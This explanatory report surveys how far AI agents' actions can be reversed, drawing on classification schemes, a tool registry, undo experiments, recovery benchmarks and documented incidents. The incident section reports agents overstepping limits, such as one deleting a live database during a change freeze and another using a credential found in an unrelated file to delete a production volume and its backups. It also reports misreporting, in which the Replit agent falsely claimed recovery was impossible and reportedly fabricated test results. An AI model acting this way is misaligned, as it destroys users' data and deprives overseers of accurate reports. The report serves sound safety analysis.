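Agents can often reverse changes to files and database rows exactly, provided someone saved the old version and nobody has relied on the new one. They usually can't reverse an order, a payment or a message, only offset it, and nobody can take back a disclosed secret. An effect can also become harder to reverse as other agents build on it.

### Conditions for exact restoration

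An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only under three conditions, according to Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

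Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others. An audit log may show a user's previous access rights, but an agent without permission to change those rights can't restore them. Another agent may have a saved copy of a web page and permission to republish it, but customers have already seen the wrong price on the page.

Waghmare and Sufi use "outsiders" to mean people and programs that whoever is acting does not control. In a team of agents, it is safer to count the other agents as outsiders too, because they keep what they have already read.

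### One scale from several

Researchers have proposed several scales for how fully an action can be reversed. Zhai and colleagues name their four classes idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They use "idempotent" to mean read-only, although an action that is idempotent in the usual sense, such as deleting a file, may be impossible to reverse.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions of agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen into three classes. Ticking a box on an unsent form is reversible, sending a mistaken notification is compensable because the agent can send a cancellation, and deleting an account's archives is irreversible.

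*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) scores each action for reversibility from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse scores w, the rule writer's confidence in that inverse. An action with only a partial remedy scores w × (1 − loss). For example, if the confidence is 0.9 and a cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.3, the score is 0.63. An action that uses something up or has an effect outside the system scores 0. A person chooses these numbers in advance, so the scores are judgements rather than measurements.

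Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, R0 to R4. Four plain classes cover most of what these scales have in common:

| Class | Meaning | Zhai and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing outside the agent changes | Idempotent | Not included | R0 | Not included |
| Restorable | The agent can bring back the exact earlier state | Reversible | Reversible | R1 | Exact inverse |
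| Compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known cost | Compensable | Compensatable | R2 | Partial remedy |
| Irreversible | No action restores the earlier state or makes up for the effect | Irreversible | Irreversible | R4 | Score of 0 |

The remaining class, R3, covers effects whose reversal needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. It combines how far a recovery can go with who has to help, and recording the two separately is clearer. For example, a cancelled supplier order is compensable if the supplier agrees to reinstate it, but the shop can't rely on the supplier agreeing.

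Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi classify any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction can prevent most of the harm from a wrong delivery date if the customer reads it in time, but it can't make someone forget a medical record they were sent by mistake. An email's class therefore depends on what it contained and what the recipient has done since.

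### Reversible at what cost?

Labels such as "reversible" also don't show how much it costs to undo an action. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) ask whether an agent can reverse an action within a budget, k. They find the lowest cost of undoing each possible outcome, then take the highest of these costs.

In their example, an agent shops online, and every step costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. To reverse an order before the item ships, the agent cancels the order, finds the item again and puts it back in the cart, for a total of 3. After the item ships, the agent has to return it instead of canceling, which raises the total to 12. A budget that covers reversing the order in either case must therefore be at least 12.

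Even a budget of 12 may not be enough, because the item may become unavailable while the agent is adding it to the cart, and the agent would then have to search again. This could happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no limit. By contrast, the agent can always undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that agents ask a person before taking any action whose worst-case cost is unacceptable.

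### A registry of 536 tools

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published labels for 536 tools from 20 servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the MCP standard. They labelled 333 of the tools read-only. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable.

Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with two other sources. The first was MCP's own hints, which they converted into their five classes. According to the standard's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool's provider can use these hints to state whether the tool is read-only, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool reaches outside systems. The second was a human reviewer, who rated a sample of tools with help from an AI system.

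| Class | Tools in the registry | Labels that matched the hints | Labels that matched the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, read-only | 333 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| Total | 536 | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

The three sources mostly agree about read-only and irreversible tools but rarely about the classes in between. Those classes matter most for recovery because they determine whether an agent should attempt an undo and what kind.

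The hints differed from the labels for 118 tools. One reason is that no hint records whether a remedy exists, so the conversion cannot produce the compensable class. Hints can also be wrong. The standard's blog warns that a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, so programs should not rely on hints from unknown servers. Ten of the tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled irreversible had a read-only hint.

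When the reviewer disagreed with the registry, the reviewer usually chose a more severe class. Of the 31 tools the registry labeled restorable, the reviewer rated 15 compensable, 10 hard to recover and 5 irreversible. Some of the differences came from unclear rules. For example, changing a shared document may notify a colleague. The registry generally ignores such side effects, but a reviewer may count them as disclosure.

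Neither comparison shows which labels are right. Sufi, the reviewer, approved most of the AI system's suggestions in batches, and at least one suggestion was wrong because it overlooked a browser tool's option to write to a file. Waghmare and Sufi also drafted the registry with AI assistance. Their program passed all 738 checks of its rules, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows them. The registry also doesn't record how often agents use each tool, so it doesn't show what share of agents' actions is irreversible.

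### Undoing a change after someone else's edit

Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery directly. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases another writer then edited it. They compared three ways to undo the agent's edit. The first restores the whole saved copy. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a *three-way merge*, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's edit.

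| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Leaves the file for a person to fix |

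Each result was the same for all four versions of the text. The merge was the most useful method, because it kept the later work and stopped when it couldn't separate the two edits.

Similar problems arose with Git, which stores a software project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. Git's usual way of undoing the latest commit worked in an ordinary case. If the agent had made its commit while merging two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place.

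In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and the researchers undid this by deleting it. The deletion would also have destroyed any row that someone had added in the meantime. The database would still have matched its original state, so a check against that state would have passed. *EvoUndo* (2026), which studies recovery for agents that modify their own supporting software, uses a stricter test. An undo must remove the mistaken change, keep later valid changes and alter nothing else.

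Another SQLite tool changed existing rows and committed each change immediately, so a later rollback command could not undo it. The researchers instead saved the old value and restored it only if the row still held the agent's value. This reversed the mistake without overwriting later changes to that row or disturbing edits to other rows. The registry labels this tool irreversible because of the worst it could do, but this particular use was reversible because the old value had been saved.

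Whether an effect can be undone sometimes depends on the user's browser. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Plain text boxes came back intact in Chromium and Firefox but empty in Safari, while text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

These were small, artificial tests, and the later writer always finished before the undo began. They show how an undo can fail, but not how often this happens in practice.

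### Effect by effect

The table gives the usual class of each effect when the owner has prepared reasonably well. Without a saved copy, many restorable effects become irreversible.

| Effect | Usual class | Means of reversal | Time window | Usual residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits | Restorable | Restore a saved copy or merge out the edit | Until the copy expires or someone edits the same lines | What people did after reading the wrong version |
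| Database rows | Restorable | Roll back before commit, or put back saved values afterwards | Until the saved values expire or someone changes the same row | Decisions based on the wrong value |
| Cloud resources | Restorable or compensable | Recreate them from saved settings and restore the data from a backup | As long as someone keeps the backup | Downtime and data newer than the backup |
| Merged code | Restorable | Add a change that reverses it | No fixed limit, but harder once other code builds on it | Whatever the faulty code did while it ran |
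| Released code | Compensable | Withdraw it or publish a corrected version | Often short, and may end when others depend on the code | Copies that people have already installed |
| Orders | Compensable | Cancel them or return the goods | Cheapest before shipping | Fees, delays and missed alternatives |
| Payments | Compensable | Cancel before settlement, or ask for a refund | Before settlement, or while the recipient can and will repay | Fees and time without the money |
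| Messages | Compensable or irreversible | Send a correction | Until the reader acts | What the reader knows or has done |
| Disclosed data | Irreversible | None, though the owner can ask recipients to delete it | None | Copies and knowledge outside the owner's control |
| Disclosed credentials | Compensable | Replace the password or key | Until someone uses it | Anything an intruder did first |
| Agent memory | Restorable | Correct the entry and everything made from it | Until another agent reads it | Summaries, copies and later actions |
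| Models trained on bad data | Restorable if an earlier version exists | Return to that version, or retrain without the data | As long as someone keeps the version or the data | Lost later training and output already in use |
| Physical actions | Any class except read-only | Move, repair or replace things | Until something breaks or gets used up | Wear, waste or injury |

Zhai and colleagues call a settled payment irreversible. The payer can't take the money back alone, but a refund can still make up for most mistaken payments.

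Changes to cloud resources can't always be undone. Recreating a server doesn't bring back data that nobody saved, and other systems may have failed while the server was missing. According to the blog post *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026), letting an agent experiment becomes a question of liability when it shuts down infrastructure that other systems depend on.

### Released code and leaked secrets

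npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, shows how quickly a time window can close. The owner of a new package can withdraw it within 72 hours, as long as no other public package depends on it. After that, the owner can withdraw it only if it also had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and has a single owner. In other cases, the owner can only mark the package as deprecated.

After an owner withdraws a package version from npm, nobody can ever reuse that version number. If the owner withdraws the whole package, npm also blocks its name for 24 hours, so an agent that withdraws the wrong package while trying to undo a mistake can't immediately restore it.

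If the package contained a secret, even withdrawing the package quickly is too late. In an older post, npm explains that other people run several thousand copies of the registry, which receive each new public package within two or three seconds. It therefore advises owners to change whatever secrets they can. Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but there is no similar remedy for a customer's home address.

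### Agent memory

Information from a deleted memory can remain in whatever agents have made from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists summaries and search indexes among the places where it can remain, and *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) adds saved outputs and *skills*, which are reusable procedures an agent has derived from experience. A system may also have to repair one item before it can rebuild another from it.

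*Stashbird* (2026) is a memory system for conversational agents. When it deletes an episode, it keeps a stored relation, such as a link between a customer and a city, only if another episode supports it. It also marks affected summaries for rewriting and excludes them from search results until they are rewritten.

This doesn't undo actions outside the memory. Ding and colleagues suggest linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. Someone who finds a bad record could then list the payments and messages that need compensation.

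### Models trained on bad data

If a company trains a model on its agents' records and some of those records are false, the model doesn't store the mistake in a single entry that can be deleted. Retraining from scratch without the false records would remove their influence, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes this as computationally infeasible in most cases.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected data with less computation than retraining from scratch. One exact method, SISA, divides the training data into parts and saves checkpoints during training, so only the affected part needs retraining. But the developer has to set this up before training, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds it too resource-intensive for large language models.

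Approximate unlearning methods take less computation, but they may suppress information without removing it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which supposedly forgotten information came back after researchers stored the model's weights at lower precision or trained the model on related material. Restoring a version saved before the bad training is more reliable, but the model loses everything useful it has learned since.

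### How dependents change the class

Dependents can make a mistake harder to reverse in three ways. An outside reader may learn information that they can't be made to unlearn, a later writer may add work that simply restoring the earlier state would erase, or another agent may take an irreversible action because of the mistake. In the third case, the original change may still be easy to reverse, but reversing it won't undo the other agent's action.

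*AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for that case. Its method is for robots that may be acting on a false belief, such as which of several cups is the least full. The rollback cost, B, is the cost of reversing every action the robot has already taken because of the belief, directly or indirectly. Steps shared by several reversals count once, and cancelling an action that is planned but not yet taken may add nothing to B. If any of the completed actions is irreversible, B is infinite, the rollback is infeasible, and the robot has to refer the problem elsewhere.

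The method also helps to decide whether to check a belief before reversing anything. Suppose q is the probability that the belief is wrong and r is the cost of a check that settles the matter. If the robot can't simply ignore the problem, checking first is cheaper on average when

r < (1 − q) × B

Suppose the shop thinks there is a 60% chance that its stock entry is wrong. Reversing the dependents would cost €200 and counting the shelf would cost €10. The right-hand side is 0.4 × €200 = €80, so the shop should count first. If it were 98% sure the entry was wrong, the right-hand side would be €4, and it should start the repair without counting. The formula applies only if B is finite and the shop can deal with each doubtful belief separately.

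Liu and colleagues tested their method in simulations of a robot pouring liquids. It succeeded in 99.9% of 4,900 runs in which every action was reversible, but in only 50% of 1,200 runs from the irreversible group. A version given the exact set of wrong beliefs also succeeded in 50% of the irreversible group. Better diagnosis lowered the average loss but couldn't raise the success rate, because the robot's earlier actions had already limited how many runs could succeed.

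In a more detailed simulation of 32 scenarios, AquaMend recovered in 28, an older troubleshooting method in 25, and restarting the task in 24. The difference in average loss between AquaMend and the older method was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues have not tested AquaMend on a physical robot.

Kang and colleagues apply a similar rule to software by giving a sequence of reversals the score of its lowest-scoring step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.63 and 0, the sequence scores 0. This identifies the step that blocks a full reversal, but it ignores the number of steps. Ten refunds that each score 0.8 get the same score as one, although they cost more. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up costs.

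Partial repair can still be worthwhile under either rule. An infinite cost means the system can't reverse the whole compounded action, but it may still be able to reverse or offset most of it. It is therefore more useful to classify each effect separately and use the weakest-step rule only to predict whether the whole action can be reversed.

### Classes in the stock-count example

When the shop discovers the wrong stock figure, the effects fall into these classes:

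| Effect | Class | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stock entry of 1,200 | Compensable | Subtracting 1,080 corrects the record, but other agents have already used the wrong figure |
| 120 orders that the shop can fill | Compensable, but correct | The shop should leave them in place |
| 180 orders that it can't fill | Compensable | The shop can reschedule them, or cancel and refund them |
| 120 true confirmations | Irreversible, but correct | They need no repair |
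| 180 false confirmations | Compensable at first, then irreversible | Whether the correction arrives before the customer relies on the first email |
| Cancelled order for 500 units | Compensable, with the supplier's agreement | Whether the supplier, or another one, still has the goods |
| "Overstocked" note | Restorable at first, then compensable | Whether another agent has read it |
| Corrected product description | Restorable, but correct | The shop should leave it in place |

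Under the weakest-step rule, the whole compounded action becomes irreversible once one customer relies on a false confirmation, for instance by turning down the last unit at another shop. The first shop can still correct its stock record, replace the note and refund that customer's order.

An earlier correction would have produced a better outcome. Before any other agent read the entry, the intake agent could have restored the record exactly and entered 120. After the sales agent accepted the orders but before the emails went out, the shop could have rescheduled 180 orders and sent those customers an accurate delivery date in their first email. If it had also acted before the purchasing agent cancelled the supplier order, the 500 units would still have been on their way.

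## What was recovered in real incidents?

In the best-documented incidents, people recovered most of the lost data or work, usually from a copy or source material that the deletion hadn't reached. These incidents are simpler than the stock-count example because each began with an obvious deletion instead of a plausible wrong number. They are therefore better evidence about restoring data than about repairing work that other agents have based on it.

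| Incident | What disappeared | What worked | Time | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | A live database | A rollback to a checkpoint | About a week at most | No lasting loss of data reported |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database and, it seemed, its recent backups | An old backup, then a recovery by the hosting company | Three days | A weekend of normal business |
| Personal website, July 2026 | The contents of 22 tables | Partial backups and copies kept elsewhere | Not reported | Some of the content |
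| Swedish television season, October 2026 | A finished edit, deleted by human error | A new edit from the raw footage | Premiere moved from November to 2027 | The original edit |

### A rollback that the agent had ruled out

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with an agent from the company Replit. The agent then deleted the app's live database. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a freeze that should have prevented any change to live systems. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

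The agent wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ran a rollback anyway and got the data back. An article from the following week, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery, so it is unclear how much Lemkin did alone.

Replit had already documented the rollback feature. According to its guide, quoted by The Stack, a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and discards every later change, including changes to the database and the agent's conversation. If changes were frozen after the checkpoint, a rollback should discard little good work.

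The agent's false claim could have made recovery harder. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started re-entering the records by hand, and a later rollback would have erased the new entries. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists fake data and fabricated test results among the agent's reported actions, so the agent's statements were unreliable evidence of the damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund. SFist (2025) reports that he also announced better rollback and a separation between live and development databases.

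### Backups deleted with the data

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found a credential for Railway in an unrelated file and deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups.

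Press accounts disagree about the credential and about who makes the coding tool, Cursor. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes the credential as an AWS key. Crane and Railway (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) both say it was a Railway token. Crane had created it to manage web domains without realising that it could delete volumes. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied only the model that Cursor was running, Claude Opus 4.6.

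Crane and Railway also disagree about how much access Railway's tokens gave. Crane writes that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

PocketOS first restored the newest backup it could reach, which was three months old. The rental firms could use the software again, but every booking and new account from those three months was missing. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records, which had survived because they were outside the deleted volume.

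After the old backup was restored, Stripe kept billing customers who had joined in the previous three months, although their accounts no longer existed in the database. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. The same kind of mismatch arises when only one of two communicating programs returns to an old checkpoint.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reproduced the post in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all its data back. He says the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable". Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, but he doesn't say which copy it used.

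After Railway recovered the data, PocketOS probably still had to merge two versions of the database. The recovered version presumably stopped at the moment of the deletion, while the rental firms had spent the weekend working in the three-month-old version. Replacing the older version with the recovered one would have erased the weekend's bookings. The firms also lost the time they had spent rebuilding records that Railway later recovered.

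### A live database mistaken for a disposable one

On 28 July 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website. The developer had given it direct access to the database to repair its structure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent used a command from the database tool Prisma that needs a second, disposable database to work in, but gave the command the live database's address instead.

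In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) explains that Prisma wipes the disposable database at the start of every run without asking. Madden blames such losses more on unsafe tools than on agents. Prisma had an interest in this explanation because it was promoting a new version that doesn't need a disposable database, but its documentation had long warned that using the same address for the disposable and main databases might delete everything.

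The wipe affected all 22 tables. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, lists losses including nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from outdated instructions that didn't mention the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two disappeared entirely. The developer therefore had to repair the database's structure as well as its contents.

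The agent stopped within minutes and told the developer what it had done. Backups covered only part of the data, and the developer found more elsewhere. Most of the content was eventually recovered or rebuilt, according to the AI Incident Database. The developer could write a new description of a software tool, but could recover a lost review only from a copy or from the person who wrote it.

### A television season edited twice

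In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season, destroying many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown.

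Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim the next day, but also reported TV4's finding that "the human factor" was to blame. By 19 October TV4 had denied the story outright. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error had caused the deletion, no AI was involved and a backup had failed. TV4 was investigating its own programme, but the competing account has no named source, so the incident shouldn't count as an agent's mistake.

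The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again. Re-editing resembles Brown and Patterson's replay of email, but it takes far longer and the editors have to make each choice again. Similarly, if an agent's finished report disappeared but its sources survived, another run could produce a usable report, though probably not the same one.

### Programs that acted on the error

Few public accounts describe a second agent acting on the first one's mistake, and this didn't happen in any of the four incidents above. The closest documented examples involve ordinary programs. In one, Stripe kept billing customers whose accounts had disappeared.

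Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a clearer case, in which a coding agent wiped a live database after picking up the password from a settings file on a developer's computer. The app stayed online and worked normally, but it could no longer distinguish returning customers from new ones. It added a new user to the empty database 72 seconds after the wipe.

A new account like this complicates the recovery. Suppose a customer logs in after a wipe, gets a new account and places an order. Restoring the whole backup would bring back her old account but erase the order. Adding the old records to the new ones would keep the order but might leave her with two accounts. The longer the app stays online, the more records someone will have to merge, so it makes sense to stop the app from writing to the database before starting a recovery.

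In Wisp's case, the new user record also helped to establish when the wipe happened. The agent's saved session contained the exact command, and its time matched the new user's appearance. The session also contained a note showing that the agent believed it was only reading data. The flawed action was therefore much easier to find than in the failure-attribution benchmarks, where no sign of the mistake is as obvious as an empty database.

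Sometimes an agent compounds its own error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent tried to undo a mistake by deleting what it took to be a temporary backup but was actually the user's home directory. Drawing on Railway's experience, Abdelwahab similarly warns that an agent tends to carry on after a mistake and may make things worse, whereas a person who notices one usually stops and asks for help.

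Few reported cases involve several agents, but such cases may not be rare. An empty database is obvious and makes a good news story. But if five agents relied on a wrong stock figure, customers would see only late deliveries, and the shop might never trace them to an agent. Crane and Madden both list further deletions by agents, but Crane was in a dispute with the companies involved and Madden was promoting a product. Their lists are useful for finding cases but not for estimating how often agents cause such losses.

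### What decided how much came back

A backup is little help if the command that deletes the data can also delete the backup. In late February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with AI, and their backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that the agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers from a written description. According to The Blaze, the founder, Alexey Grigorev, noticed during a server move that a tracking file was missing. He uploaded it, expecting the agent to use it to correct the move, but the agent deleted everything the file tracked.

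If there is no separate copy, recovery depends on what remains on the damaged device. Tom's Hardware reports that a Google agent wiped a user's drive, then advised the user to stop using the drive and try recovery software. The user tried one program, but it recovered no images, videos or other media.

The age of the last good copy determines how much people have to rebuild. If PocketOS had been able to reach a backup from the previous night, it would have lost less than a day of bookings instead of three months. Outside records could replace only some of the lost data. Stripe's records, for example, showed who had paid but would not normally show which car a customer had been assigned.

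A delay before permanent deletion would have made the PocketOS recovery much simpler. Railway already waited 48 hours when a customer deleted a volume through its website, but deletions through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to cancel. Railway has since extended that delay to API deletions and now also delays the deletion of backups. A delay works well for deletions because people tend to notice them quickly. It would not help with a wrong stock figure, which deletes no records and may go unnoticed for more than two days.

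PocketOS also needed Railway's help, because it couldn't reach the surviving copy on its own. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. But Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site copies whether or not a customer has set up backups, so this customer's volume may have been recoverable too.

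Railway may have tried harder for PocketOS because Crane's post got so much attention, or the two cases may have differed technically. Either way, customers can't rely on a copy that their provider hasn't promised to restore. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and he had already started using the old backup. He wants providers to publish recovery commitments, which would help customers decide whether to wait for a recent copy or rebuild from an old one.

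## How reliably do agents and their frameworks carry out an undo?

People carried out most recoveries in real incidents. Agents are much less reliable, and most models rarely correct an earlier mistake even when someone tells them which action was wrong. Programs that record an agent's actions and reverse them can help, but researchers have tested them on only a few tasks and hardly ever on a mistake that other agents have built on.

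A developer can choose among three designs: ask the model to clean up, plan a compensation for every step before the work starts, or have a fixed program reverse the steps recorded in a log.

### Asking the model to clean up

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested what agents do after a mistake. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated customer service, personal apps and other work with tools. For example, an agent might switch on roaming for the wrong phone line and receive a success message, so nothing alerts it to the error. They restored the situation just after each error and had models continue from there. Most of the models inherited another model's history, as a new agent would if the shop asked it to repair the purchasing agent's work.

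A full recovery meant correcting the error, leaving protected data intact and finishing the task. In customer service, the agent also had to tell the user about the error, follow the company's rules and make no false claims. The table shows the results for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, and for all 12 models together.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: full recovery | All models: error corrected | All models: full recovery |
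|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an error had occurred | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Ten of the 12 models were open-weight and some were small, so the combined figures are weak evidence of how the strongest agents perform. GPT-6.1-sol's results also exclude the personal apps, so they cover 75 of the 129 errors.

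For most models, only the repair plan made a difference. The plan described what the wrong action had changed and, where possible, gave a tested way to reverse it. So for most agents, someone has to work out the repair as well as find the flawed action.

Before testing the models, Dokme and colleagues found a working fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix and classed the other 57 as unknown. With a plan, the best model fully recovered from only 54% of the 37 fixable errors outside the personal apps.

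Correcting an error and finishing the task were largely separate outcomes. With a repair plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 customer-service errors but never fulfilled the user's original request. In the personal apps, 84 runs completed the task, but 40 of them left the original error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. A test that checked only whether the agent finished the task would count those 40 runs as successes.

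Some corrections didn't last. In one group of tasks, agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 84 runs, but later reversed the correction in 13 of them. In a separate check, the researchers made the correction themselves, and the agents undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. One possible reason is that the agent's history still showed the wrong action as a success. Whoever repairs a shared record should therefore check it again after the agents resume work.

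The researchers also traced 30 runs to find when a repair became impossible. In the nine runs where they could identify the exact moment, it was the mistaken action itself, so noticing the error sooner would not have helped. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run.

### When an agent doesn't know whether its action worked

An undo is itself a series of tool calls, any of which can fail. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure in which a service carries out a request but the confirmation never arrives. It runs 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, with and without this fault.

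Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of runs without the fault, but only 46.7% of the same runs when the fault occurred. Simply repeating the request duplicated its effect in 53.3% of all trials. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did worse than the Llama models, recovering in only 21.5% of cases with simple retries.

Recovery depended more on the services than on the models. Adding idempotency keys raised the commercial models' recovery rate only to 33.2%, because just three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised the keys. When the researchers made every service recognise them, the rate rose to 97.2%.

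Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. The next table covers four workflows with the commercial models and counts only runs that succeeded without the fault.

| When the fault occurred | Recovered by simply retrying | Recovered by checking first, then retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the service changed anything | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through a change with several steps | 0% | 26% |
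| After the change, but before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Checking did little to help agents repair half-finished changes. In one workflow the agent couldn't see the half-finished upload, and in another a leftover lock file blocked the repair. To repair such changes, an agent needs to see what happened and have a tool that can fix it.

UndoBench mainly measures whether an agent can finish a task without causing duplicates, rather than whether it can undo actions. Sah and colleagues did not test faults during compensation, although the confirmation for a refund can be lost just like the confirmation for a payment.

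### Planning the compensations in advance

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, describe a system that prepares for failures before a team of agents starts work. It applies the saga model to plans written by a language model:

1. A person approves a plan, such as a trip with flights, hotels and a train.
2. A language model turns the plan into a workflow and records which steps depend on which.
3. The model creates an agent to carry out each step and another to compensate for it.
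4. A separate validation agent checks each result before the system accepts it.
5. If a check fails, the system finds the affected steps and compensates for them in reverse order of dependence.
6. The validation agent checks the resulting state, and the system plans the affected part again.

A compensation can also prompt a review of other bookings. If the system cancels a flight, it reconsiders the hotel and train the traveller would have used. This selective approach could suit the stock-count example, because it aims to leave unaffected work alone. But it works only if the plan includes the dependent actions, and nobody planned for the purchasing agent to cancel a supplier order because of a typing error.

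Chang and Geng tested the system on four planning problems. In one, a family had to cook Thanksgiving dinner and collect relatives from an airport after a flight delay. The language model Claude 3.7, working alone, revised the plan in a way that left the oven unattended and moved dinner past its deadline. This failure shows why a separate check is useful, but the task was to rearrange a schedule, which is easier than reversing payments or bookings that have already gone through.

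### Compensating from a log

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave the planning to the agent and give the recovery to a fixed program. A developer can add RAC to an existing agent without rewriting it. The program intercepts every tool call and works as follows:

1. Before the call, it records the tool and its inputs in a log and marks the call as pending.
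2. If the call succeeds, it saves the result and marks the call as completed.
3. If the call fails for a reason that looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
4. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
5. If no alternative works, it starts a rollback. It rebuilds the order of the agent's actions from the log and reverses it, so that later actions come before those they may depend on.
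6. For each action, it finds a tool with the opposite effect, works out the inputs and runs it.
7. It adds an account of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context, so the agent can decide what to do next.

To find the opposite tool, RAC first looks for a pair that a developer has specified in the agent's settings or in the tool's MCP description. For instance, the description of a flight-booking tool can name the cancellation tool. If RAC finds no pair, it uses a language model to choose one.

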